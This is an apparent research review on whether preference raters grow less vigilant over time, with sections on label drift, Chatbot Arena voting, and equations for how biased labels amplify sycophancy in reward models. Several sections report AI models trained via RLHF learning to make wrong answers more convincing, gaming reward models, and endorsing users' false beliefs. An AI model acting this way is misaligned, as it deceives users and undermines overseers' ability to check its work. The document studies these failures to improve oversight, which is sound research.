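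The experiments on trust mostly didn't measure how carefully people checked the AI's answers. They asked people how capable an AI seemed or whether they would use it again, and higher trust needn't mean less checking. Bo and colleagues come closer, because they recorded what students did with each piece of advice. In interactions that involved a misconception, students relied on bad advice 47% of the time with the agreeing chatbot and 3% of the time with the correcting one. But an interaction could count as over-reliance only if the chatbot confirmed a mistaken idea, which the correcting chatbot seldom did, so the difference mainly reflects how much bad advice each chatbot gave. The share of bad advice that students rejected would be a better measure of their scrutiny.

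The most suggestive evidence is a questionnaire item in the experiment on self-driving cars. Sun and Wang measured "reactance", the irritation and resistance people feel when someone seems to be pushing them. One of the eight items was "I found myself looking for flaws" in how the responses presented information. People whose chatbot agreed with them scored 2.09 on the whole scale, compared with 2.75 for people whose chatbot kept presenting both sides. Agreement may have made people less inclined to look for faults. But the score combines that item with others about anger and annoyance, and an annoyed person who looks for flaws isn't necessarily good at finding real ones.

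If the effect is real, a rater who shares the user's mistaken view would search a correction for faults and let an agreeing response pass, even if their total effort stayed the same. This uneven scrutiny would push labels towards agreement, as the third link of the hypothesis requires, and it would be strongest when raters judge replies to their own messages. But it wouldn't require raters to have seen agreeable outputs before.

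None of these experiments varies how agreeable a model is over a series of items and then measures how many errors people catch. Ibrahim and colleagues varied agreement for three weeks, but their main outcomes were feelings and intentions. Beck and colleagues counted missed errors in their experiment on emissions figures, but they varied whether the first three figures were correct. A study combining the two designs would need to keep the agreeing and neutral outputs equally accurate during the weeks of exposure, with agreement limited to matters of opinion or to cases where the user is right. Sycophantic models usually make more mistakes than neutral ones, and raters who notice those mistakes may become more careful.

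## How stable preference labels are from one session to the next

To show that months of agreeable outputs made raters more lenient, a researcher first needs to know how much the same rater's labels vary anyway. If people often judge the same response differently on two occasions, a small lasting shift is hard to detect. Several studies have measured this variation, and a few followed raters long enough to see whether their standards moved in one direction.

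### Explaining a choice they never made

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how firmly people hold a preference they have just stated. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from hh-rlhf and picked the better one in each pair. After half of the choices, a new page showed the chosen response and asked for a reason. But on four trials per participant, the page instead showed the rejected response under the heading "You selected this response as the better one". Psychologists call it "choice blindness" when people fail to notice such a swap, and had earlier demonstrated it with photographs of faces.

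Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people objected to none of theirs. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page swapped in the other response, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information" about brightness.

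Participants gave reasons that drew on the swapped response, as in the Lucifer example, in only 42 of the 200 cases. In 69 cases their reasons fitted the response they had originally chosen, and in 71 they were too vague to tell. Some participants may have noticed something odd and not mentioned it, since a swap counted as detected only if they explicitly said that the response on the page wasn't the one they had selected. They also couldn't look back at the pair.

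Many participants may have had little preference to begin with. Their choices matched the labels already in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Someone who finds two responses about equally good has no strong reason to remember which one they picked. So the experiment shows that people's commitment to a label can be very weak, but not that their original choices were careless.

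It also can't show a decline in scrutiny. Each person took part once, and Wu acknowledges that the design doesn't address drift over time. No group saw more agreeable responses than another. The result does suggest why raters might not notice their own drift, because people who can't recall what they chose a minute ago are unlikely to realize that they would have chosen differently in March. (How much damage unstable labels do in training is a separate question, which Wu also studied.)

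### Different ratings for the same thing

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets in which people gave ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, people rated AI responses, and in PluriHarms they rated how harmful a user's prompt was. The researchers found cases where the same person had rated identical or very similar material more than once, and counted a gap of at least 15 points as inconsistent. In PRISM, 20% of 683 comparisons were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 36% of 673 were. One PRISM annotator rated an AI's routine greeting in reply to "Hello" on three occasions, and gave it 10, 50 and 100.

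The PluriHarms figure is harder to interpret because its comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts. The researchers concluded that in four of those pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other, so a gap in the ratings could be correct. For the three pairs that meant the same thing in different words, about 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points, which is still a lot.

Inconsistent annotators also tended to be more permissive. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half did. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall mean rating by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the two halves, but they describe the full 13.2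 points as the shift in the mean from this filtering.

If unstable raters are also lenient, carelessness might push labels in one direction, as the third link of the hypothesis requires. But the same pattern could arise because ratings near the top of the scale have little room to vary, so someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look both strict and consistent.

The comparison is also between different people and does not show anyone becoming more permissive. The researchers measured the size of each gap but did not test whether the later rating was higher or lower. The harm ratings were of users' prompts, so they did not involve agreeable outputs.

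### Labels that change over a project

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, the three students who labelled Setswana tweets by sentiment gave longer runs of identical labels and agreed with one another less as the work went on. Their agreement score fell from 92 in the first full batch to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random labelling would give. Labelling without much thought could explain both trends.

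Scheduling may explain more of the fall. The agreement score was 98 when all three students labelled a tweet within the same minute, but 65 when more than a day passed between the first label and the last. Labels in later batches were more spread out in time, possibly because of coursework deadlines, and in the seventh batch the average gap was over 20 days.

The three students reached the same tweet within the same minute 901 times, so they were probably working in the same session and may have talked about the tweets, although they were supposed to work independently. If so, the early agreement scores were too high, and the fall exaggerates how much the labelling deteriorated. The fall also doesn't show how each student's labelling changed. One student may have become stricter, another may have become more lenient, or all three may have become less careful.

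*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) found that annotation quality rose with practice. Nine full-time annotators judged whether a source document supported what an AI system had written, and a lead from their own team rechecked a sample of their work after each round. For summaries, the share of judgements that passed rose from 67% in the first round to 87%, 94% and then 100%, where it stayed for the last four rounds. The average time per summary fell from 308 seconds to 264.

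The first figure rests on only about five judgements, though, and the other tasks showed no improvement. Quality stayed between 97% and 100% for conversational answers and fell from 100% to 94% for descriptions of tables. The lead may also have shared the team's habits. On one set of conversational answers, the annotators matched an expert consensus about whether the source supported the answer only 78% of the time, compared with 99% in the lead's checks of conversational answers overall. Even so, the results show that repeated labelling needn't make people worse at it, at least when they get feedback on their errors, as these annotators did during training.

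### Showing raters the same item twice

Hidden repeats measure drift more directly, because the rater judges the same item twice without knowing it. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used them in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than", which has become much more common in research papers since people began writing with language models. Two of the researchers read 1,000 uses of the phrase and marked each as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers the uses came from. In each of two batches, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers.

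One annotator gave the same label to 61 of the 80 repeats and the other to 67. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, while the second changed two to "annoying" and none away. There was no clear drift in either direction. However, only about one use in ten was annoying in the first place, so few labels could show increasing leniency.

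The repeats also compared early and late judgements within a single batch, so they couldn't detect changes between batches, and there may have been some. The second annotator found 5.6% of the uses in 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which the annotators labelled on a different day. The first annotator's rate was steady at about 11.5% across both batches but rose to 17.9% in a later set. The researchers suspect this annotator had become more sensitive to the phrase. Studying the first batch's results before labelling the second could have had the same effect.

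If these increases are real, the annotators became stricter, as Levari and colleagues would predict for a fault that is visible at a glance. But the annotators' labels provide no evidence about faults that raters have to search for.

### Standards that adapt to the outputs

Raters may also change their minds about what counts as a fault. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), nine people with coding experience graded a language model's outputs to help build automatic checks. The model had to pick out the names of people, companies and other entities in tweets. Grading changed the participants' standards, a change the researchers call criteria drift.

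Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria to fit what the model was doing. Two of them at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. One of these two also twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

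The relaxed rule is the closest example in this literature to what the hypothesis predicts, because the model's usual behaviour changed what people would accept. A rater who reads hundreds of answers that begin by praising the question might also stop treating praise as a fault. But the same participants also became stricter by adding criteria, and the outputs they adapted to were faulty, not especially agreeable. Relaxing a rule can also be an improvement if the original was unreasonable, as when teachers revise a marking scheme after reading some of the answers.

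The change may also be temporary. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compares the criteria that experts and lay users first wrote with those they added after reviewing outputs. Some themes became less common during the review, perhaps because the examples had narrowed people's attention. The researchers ask whether this is real drift or just a response to those particular outputs. If it is real drift, raters would carry the new standard over to the next model; otherwise, a different set of outputs might undo the change.

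### Preference data collected in successive rounds

Developers who collect labels on successive versions of a model have the most relevant data on drift, but they usually change the model and the raters at the same time. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches of human preference data, totaling over a million comparisons. Over time, raters much more often called one response only negligibly better or said they were unsure, and less often called one significantly better.

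Meta attributes the trend to improved models, which left raters choosing between two equally good responses. That is plausible, but raters who had stopped looking for differences would produce the same trend. Meta also hired more annotators and collected longer conversations as the project went on. These explanations can't be separated without a set of old pairs that raters judged again in later weeks.

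*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers a longer period, from January 2024 to April 2025, in which developers built 15 versions of a social chatbot. Before the chatbot launched, annotators compared each new version with the previous one and consistently preferred the new one more than half the time. In their comparisons with GPT-4o, the chatbot's share of wins rose from 37.4% for the third version to 46.2% for the seventh.

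The developers reasonably take this as evidence of progress, but they also trained the chatbot to score well on reward models built from annotators' preferences. If the annotators' taste had gradually shifted towards, say, warmer replies, each new version could have followed the shift and kept winning. Comparing it with GPT-4o doesn't solve this, because annotators whose taste had moved towards the chatbot's style would also like GPT-4o less. Rising win rates show that a model suits its current annotators better, but they are little evidence of whether those annotators have kept the same standards.

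### Votes on models that stayed the same

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, avoided this problem by studying models that didn't change. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt and read answers from two unnamed models. Visitors then choose the better answer, call a tie or say both are bad. The researchers kept the 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed versions.

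Visitors became harder to please. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and their share for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

A change in who was voting doesn't explain the rise. Among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month, although they identified voters by network address, so one "voter" could be several people. The rise remained when the researchers controlled for several measures of prompt difficulty, and it also appeared on easy English prompts, though harder questions might explain part of it. Visitors write their own prompts and the data don't include the text, so a subtler change in what people asked is still possible.

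Across all models on the site, including new ones, the share of "both are bad" votes barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. But the models improved enough over that period that a typical one from the end would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the start. This is what one would expect from Levari's experiments on concept change as bad answers become rarer.

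The votes also provide some evidence about attention. If voters had stopped reading carefully, their choices would have become more random, and the stronger model's share of clear wins would have moved towards a half. That share didn't change in 2024, when visitors cast most of the votes, so a large decline in attention is unlikely. Some loss of attention could still be hidden, because rejecting more pairs outright may have left voters with easier choices.

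Because the website picks the models, Chen and colleagues could also test whether what a voter had just seen affected their next vote. Seeing strong models in one comparison didn't make voters harsher in the next. But newcomers in 2024 were stricter from their first recorded vote than newcomers in 2023, so people seem to form their standards slowly, and partly through using AI elsewhere. If so, moving raters to a different project would do little to reset their standards.

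These results may not apply directly to training data, for two reasons. First, the drift was in absolute verdicts, but preference pairs are comparisons, and comparative judgements were stable in 2024. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer is an absolute verdict, so users' ratings might drift even if paid labellers' comparisons don't. Second, a "both are bad" vote doesn't record what was wrong, so stricter standards for style could hide less careful fact-checking.

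### Which way raters drift

The best evidence of drift comes from Chatbot Arena, where people became stricter as models improved. The two annotators who judged "rather than" may also have become stricter. The relaxed rule about proper nouns is the only clear example of a standard loosening, and it comes from two people in one study. In Wu's experiment, the repeated ratings and the Setswana labels, judgments were unstable but showed no direction over time. So there is little evidence that raters generally become more lenient with experience.

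None of these sources links drift to agreeable outputs. Better models may also have been more agreeable, but Chen and colleagues didn't measure that. Their steady result for the stronger model doesn't rule out a growing preference for agreement among labelers. The more agreeable model in a pair is sometimes the stronger one and sometimes the weaker, so such a preference could help the stronger model in some pairs and hurt it in others, with little net change.

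The same votes could help answer this question. A researcher could measure how often each fixed model endorses users' false beliefs, then check whether the more sycophantic model in each pair won a growing share of votes over the 15 months. This could show whether people's choices shifted towards agreement, but not why.

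## Evaluators judging a model trained on human approval

Labels can become more favourable even if the raters don't change, because training may make a model's mistakes harder to spot. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and researchers often cite it as evidence that ordinary training can produce misleading models.

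### The same evaluators, two versions of a model

In the reading task, the model received two possible answers to a question about a long passage, chose one and argued for it. An evaluator saw the question, the passage, both answers and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a competition-style problem. An evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run tests on it.

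The researchers hired 35 people for the reading task, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programming task, they hired 10 students with Python experience. They paid more for correct verdicts ($3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task). They assigned questions at random, never gave anyone the same question twice and didn't reveal which version of the model had written an answer.

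The researchers trained one version of the reading model with a task-specific reward model, built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model, built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, they rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 tests per program on average, all of them simple.

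| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The model hardly improved. With the general reward model, the share of correct answers fell by 1.8 points, and Wen and colleagues report little change in the other two cases. The last column gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators missed. It covers only questions that both versions got wrong, so a different mix of questions can't explain the rise. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of evaluators in the two reading comparisons and for 90% in programming, so a few gullible evaluators can't explain it either.

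An evaluator makes an error by approving a wrong answer or rejecting a right one, so the changes in approval and error rates reveal where the extra approvals went:

change in wrong answers approved = ½ (change in approval + change in errors − change in correctness)

Each term is a share of all answers. With the general reward model, approvals of wrong answers rose by ½ (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8) = 9.3 points, which is nearly all of the 9.4-point rise in approval. In programming, assuming correctness stayed level, the entire rise in approval came from wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, on the same assumption, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of right answers fell by about 5.

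The evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. If they had instead become more lenient, they would have approved more right answers too. With the task-specific reward model, they did worse than chance.

### How the wrong answers changed

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. One began by defending the first option and ended by defending the second, and others relied on invented evidence unrelated to the question. After training, the arguments were more consistent, the invented or selectively quoted evidence was more plausible, and the reasoning errors were subtler. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with a series of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing.

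The trained model's wrong programs were more tangled, with fewer separate functions, and contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first. They also tended to pass the evaluators' own tests. In one example, evaluators easily found the fault in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3% of the problem's full set of tests, but accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

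These answers were agreeable only in that they gave no visible reason to object. They didn't flatter the evaluators or endorse their opinions, so the experiment has little bearing on sycophancy.

Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the model that were rewarded only for correctness. These gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often, which suggests that the harm came from rewarding answers that look right rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

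More recent studies also find that errors don't become easier to detect as models improve. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models on five benchmarks. Larger models and further training made answers much more accurate, but raters found it no easier, and sometimes harder, to judge whether an answer was correct, especially when it wasn't. Most raters were language models, though a small human study supported the result. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80% and also increased misleading language. On questions about politics, for example, vague "weasel words" became about 10% more common.

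### A model that couldn't read the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) argue that flaws in the training setup may explain much of the original result. They had planned to build on the study and found the flaws while rerunning its code. They later presented the critique in the blog track of ICLR 2026.

The code cut each passage off after roughly 480 tokens (short pieces of text), although the average passage was about 5,000 tokens long. When the critics asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument but not the story, so they couldn't check the argument against the text and could reward it only for sounding right.

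A model in this position can learn to be persuasive but can hardly learn to be correct. In the critics' reruns, the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, for about 98% of questions. Even before RLHF, the version the original team released answered B 88.5% of the time.

The critics then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%.

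It's less clear which repair mattered. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but cut the text again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They had treated that fall as the sign that the model was exploiting the reward model, so its absence doesn't fit their claim that the missing text entirely explains the exploitation in the original experiment. The sign is also weak when accuracy is already near chance, because the model's arguments could become more convincing without its accuracy falling any further.

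They didn't rerun the human study, so nobody knows how often people would accept the repaired model's wrong answers. Suppose people accepted 70.2% of them, the rate for the original trained model, and 46.7% of the wrong answers from before training, as in the original study. Then they would accept about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers after training, compared with about 24 before. The user would be better off, but raters would miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

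The original team replied that the critique misreads deliberate choices as mistakes. They said they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. They added that common training software often cuts texts short, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

The first point is reasonable, since hurried raters do judge arguments without checking the source. Cutting text that the model needs is harder to defend as standard practice, because developers usually want their models to be able to answer. The original paper describes its setup as standard but mentions neither choice.

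The critique affects the programming result less. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long and were cut off, and the limit on program length may have favoured dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues didn't retest that task. The measurements of people's judgements also remain valid for the models they judged, but it is unclear how often ordinary RLHF produces models like these.

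### Harder errors or weaker attention

The evaluators may have missed more errors because the errors were harder to see or because the evaluators looked less carefully. Only the second cause fits the hypothesis that agreeable outputs make raters less vigilant. Measuring sensitivity doesn't separate the two causes, because either can lower it.

The experiment provides good evidence that the errors were harder to spot. The same people judged both versions without knowing which was which, so they were equally tired or trusting when judging each. The extra misses must therefore come from something about the answers.

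For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether exposure to the trained model made people less attentive. If a series of convincing arguments led an evaluator to check less, as the hypothesis predicts, the next answer might still come from either version of the model. The evaluator would then miss more errors from both versions, and the gap between them could stay the same.

An answer might also make people check less as they read it. Wen and colleagues measured effort to test this. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. This is fairly good evidence that they hadn't reduced their effort, at least in programming.

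In the reading task, evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions. A passage of 5,000 tokens is somewhat under 4,000 words, which most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read, so the time limit forced everyone to leave most of it unchecked. The recorded times don't show whether evaluators spent those three minutes searching the passage for contrary evidence or rereading a persuasive argument.

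The evaluators were also less likely than most to become complacent. The researchers hired 45 people for the reading task and dropped 10 after a trial round, particularly those who blindly agreed with the model. They also dropped half of the 20 programmers, some for cheating or carelessness. Those who stayed earned more for correct judgments and had to say whether each answer was correct. Annotators who only pick the response they prefer have less reason to check for errors, so the drop in accuracy among these selected evaluators is, if anything, stronger evidence that they were hard to see.

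### Testing both causes at once

The same study could measure both causes if it also compared raters who had spent several weeks on agreeable outputs with raters who had spent them on rougher, equally accurate ones. Both groups would then judge the same mixture of answers from before and after RLHF, without knowing where any of them came from. The results might look like this, with invented figures for the share of wrong answers accepted:

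| Earlier work | Wrong answers from before RLHF | Wrong answers from after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Rough outputs | 41% | 65% |
| Agreeable outputs | 49% | 73% |

The 24-point difference across a row comes from errors that are harder to spot, since the people are the same. Down a column, the answers are the same, so the 8-point difference comes from the earlier exposure. The original experiment had the equivalent of one row. Raters in the new study would also need enough time to check properly, and the software should record which parts of the source they opened. Otherwise the 8-point difference could reflect a more lenient standard instead of less checking.

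Such a study would need only about 37 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference in miss rates, if raters' underlying miss rates have a standard deviation of 10 points and each person judges 50 wrong answers. Testing raters before the exposure period would reduce that number if their miss rates are fairly stable. Keeping raters for several weeks would probably be the main expense.

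Evaluators' inattention could also mislead developers who train models to make errors easier to spot. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (2026) describes a method that uses people's judgements to sort mistakes about images into obvious and elusive ones. Training then penalizes a wrong answer more heavily if people found answers to that question hard to verify. Compared with training for accuracy alone, this made three models more accurate, and a blinded human study found some evidence that their remaining errors were easier to check. But the method treats people's failure to spot an error as a sign that the error is hard to see. If people missed obvious errors because they were inattentive, the method would classify some of those errors as elusive and penalize them too heavily.

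## How careless labels change a reward model

If some raters stop checking, the next model may or may not agree more, depending on how training turns their labels into scores and the scores into behaviour. Much of this fourth link of the hypothesis can be studied mathematically, because developers have published the formulas they use.

### From labels to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r and assumes that only the gap between two scores matters:

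P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Solving for the gap gives

r_A − r_B = ln[P / (1 − P)]

Two responses with equal scores each win half of their comparisons. A response that wins 60% of the time scores 0.41 higher than the other, and one that wins 80% of the time scores 1.39 higher.

With unlimited labels and a flexible enough reward model, training would recover these gaps exactly. If raters choose the agreeing response in 20% of mixed pairs, and all the pairs are alike, the model would score agreeing responses 1.39 lower than correcting ones, whatever the raters' reasons.

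### How training magnifies a preference

Shapira and colleagues worked out what happens when a language model trains against such scores. They analysed an ideal case in which training finds the best possible trade-off between earning a high reward and staying close to the starting model. The probability of each response then becomes

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z

Here β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this ideal case, training makes high-scoring responses more common and low-scoring ones rarer, but doesn't add any new ones.

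If all agreeing responses have one score and all corrections have another, the odds of agreement change by a factor of e^(β × gap). Suppose raters choose agreement in 60% of mixed pairs, or odds of 1.5 to 1, and β is 2. The factor is then 1.5², or 2.25, so a model that used to agree half the time now agrees 69% of the time, a larger majority than the 60% among the raters' choices.

When responses differ in quality, as real ones do, agreement becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with e^(β × reward) among the starting model's responses. When β is small, agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have the higher average reward. When β is large, the few highest-reward responses matter most, so comparing averages can give the wrong direction.

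For example, suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10% are superb and score 5. Corrections then average only 0.5, so weak optimization (a small β) increases agreement. But once β passes about 0.3, the superb corrections gain enough weight to push agreement below its starting level. A higher average reward for agreement therefore doesn't determine whether strong optimization will increase it.

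The size of the change also depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. If that share is p, then

change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β × reward) among agreeing responses and corrections. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is a half, and it shrinks towards zero when the model nearly always or nearly never agrees. With the same multiplier of 2.25, a model that agreed 50% of the time gains 19 points, one that agreed 2% of the time gains about 2 points, and one that agreed 98% of the time gains about 1.

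Biased labels should therefore do the most immediate damage on questions where the model sometimes agrees with the user and sometimes doesn't. If a model consistently answers that the sun is white, whatever the user thinks, one round of biased labels would change its answers little. But the effect compounds if the bias persists. Five rounds with the same multiplier, each starting from the previous model, would raise agreement from 2% to 54%.

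### Which labels matter

Only mixed pairs can make agreement in general score higher or lower than correction. A comparison between two agreeing responses affects only which of them scores higher. Shapira and colleagues therefore define a bias statistic that covers mixed pairs alone. They compute the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response in each pair, ln[P / (1 − P)], and average over the pairs. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, this average equals the gap in mean reward between agreeing and correcting responses.

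The average log-odds can favor one kind of response even when the other kind wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat the corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of all mixed pairs, but its average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average. A developer who only counted wins would wrongly conclude that the model scores agreement higher.

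Shapira and colleagues also built a case in which the statistic is positive but the fitted reward favours correction, because raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. They prove that this can't happen when the bias is large compared with the misfit. The case is relevant to careless raters because the pooled choices of people who judge by different standards generally don't fit a single set of scores.

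### Tests on existing reward models

The finding that 30% to 40% of prompts have a reward tilted towards agreement comes from the same paper. The researchers added a user's mistake to factual questions. The user either guessed a wrong answer while admitting to being unsure, or challenged an answer the model had already given. Challenges produced slightly more tilt. The rates were similar across three reward models with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all small by current standards. The researchers chose models trained on human comparisons, so AI-generated labels are an unlikely source of the tilt.

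The researchers acknowledge a weakness in the measurement. They got agreeing and correcting responses by giving the same generator two instructions, one to support the user and one to put accuracy first. The first instruction probably produced a more encouraging tone, which a reward model might score higher regardless of what the response agreed with. Some prompts also contain no real mistake, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and guesses blue.

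They then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour, using best-of-N selection. A model writes N responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring response becomes the answer. A larger N means stronger optimization. As N grew, the chosen answer was sycophantic more often on prompts tilted towards agreement and less often on prompts tilted towards correction.

This result is partly circular, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the winners. But it does show that a tilt measured on one generator's responses carries over to another's. In a less circular comparison of two public models, the one trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the model it started from, though a single pair can't establish a general rule.

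Stronger reward models also tend to favor answers the user suggests. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, most of them near the top of a public leaderboard. They kept only the questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred it in 24% to 63% of cases, and the leaderboard's top model did so in 31%.

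The highest figure overstates deference. It belongs to an older model that abandoned the right answer 40% of the time even when the user had suggested it, so any suggestion seems to have disrupted its answers. The next highest figure is better evidence of deference, because that model kept the right answer in 99.6% of cases when the user was right but switched to the wrong one in 58% of cases when the user was wrong.

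A reward model could also have learned to favor agreement from attentive raters who liked it, or from the language model it was built on, so none of this is evidence about whether raters were paying attention.

### A penalty for agreeing

If the reward favours agreement, a developer can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy:

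corrected reward = reward − λ (if the response endorses a false belief)

In the simple case where all agreeing responses have the same score and all corrections do too, λ is the gap between the two scores. If raters choose agreement in 60% of mixed pairs, λ is 0.41. If they already favour correction, λ is zero and nothing changes. The penalty stops agreement with users' mistakes from growing but doesn't reduce it, so a model that agreed with half of those mistakes before training will still agree with half of them afterwards.

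The formula also needs a detector for responses that endorse the user's view. Detecting endorsement is hard because a response can support a claim through its choice of facts, without explicitly agreeing. Training against an imperfect detector rewards whatever forms of agreement it misses. The penalty applies only when the user is wrong, so the developer must also recognize false beliefs. A developer who could do that reliably for every prompt would have much less need for raters to judge the facts.

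Fein and colleagues tried removing the direction in reward models' internal representations that corresponded to agreeing with the user. They couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their own penalty, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N answers less sycophantic.

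### Careless raters who guess and careless raters who lean

An invented example shows why it matters what inattentive raters do instead of checking. Suppose that attentive raters choose the agreeing response in 20% of mixed pairs and inattentive ones choose it in 65%, because it is more pleasant and they haven't noticed the error. If a share q of the labels comes from inattentive raters, agreement wins

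0.2(1 − q) + 0.65q

of mixed pairs. This passes 50% only when q is above two-thirds. If inattentive raters flip a coin instead, agreement wins 0.2(1 − q) + 0.5q, which never passes 50%. The table follows both cases through one round of training with β = 2, for a model that agreed with half of its users' mistakes beforehand.

| Inattentive share (q) | Agreement wins, if they lean | Model then agrees | Agreement wins, if they flip a coin | Model then agrees |
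|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 6% | 20% | 6% |
| One-third | 35% | 22% | 30% | 16% |
| Two-thirds | 50% | 50% | 40% | 31% |
| All | 65% | 78% | 50% | 50% |

Inattentive raters who choose labels at random weaken the correction that attentive raters supply, and can at worst cancel it. Those who lean towards agreement can reverse it, and they do harm well before that point. When they supply one-third of the labels, training still reduces sycophancy, cutting the rate at which the model endorses mistakes from 50% to 22%, but that is nearly four times the rate with attentive raters only. Someone who saw only the drop might reasonably conclude that the raters were doing their job.

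Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the same arithmetic for raters under stress. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose preference has shifted by δ, the overall preference shifts by f × δ. In their illustration, 20% of labels with a shift of 15 points move the preference within a pair from 50% to 53%, which creates a reward gap of 0.12. With β = 2, that gap multiplies the odds by 1.27 in one round. If the shift lasted ten rounds, each starting from the previous round's model, a response pattern that began at 50% would reach about 92%. They stress that nobody has measured the real values of f and δ.

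Hiring more raters from the same place may help less than a developer expects, because people who share a vendor, a schedule and a stream of material may also have the same lapses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

Research on robust training often assumes that labelling errors are random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), for instance, models fatigue and inattention by replacing a label with one drawn at random from all possible labels. It also models annotators who misjudge the strength of a preference, by moving a label one step up or down with equal probability. Neither type of error favours one kind of response, so a method that handles both well could still fail when errors favour agreeable responses.

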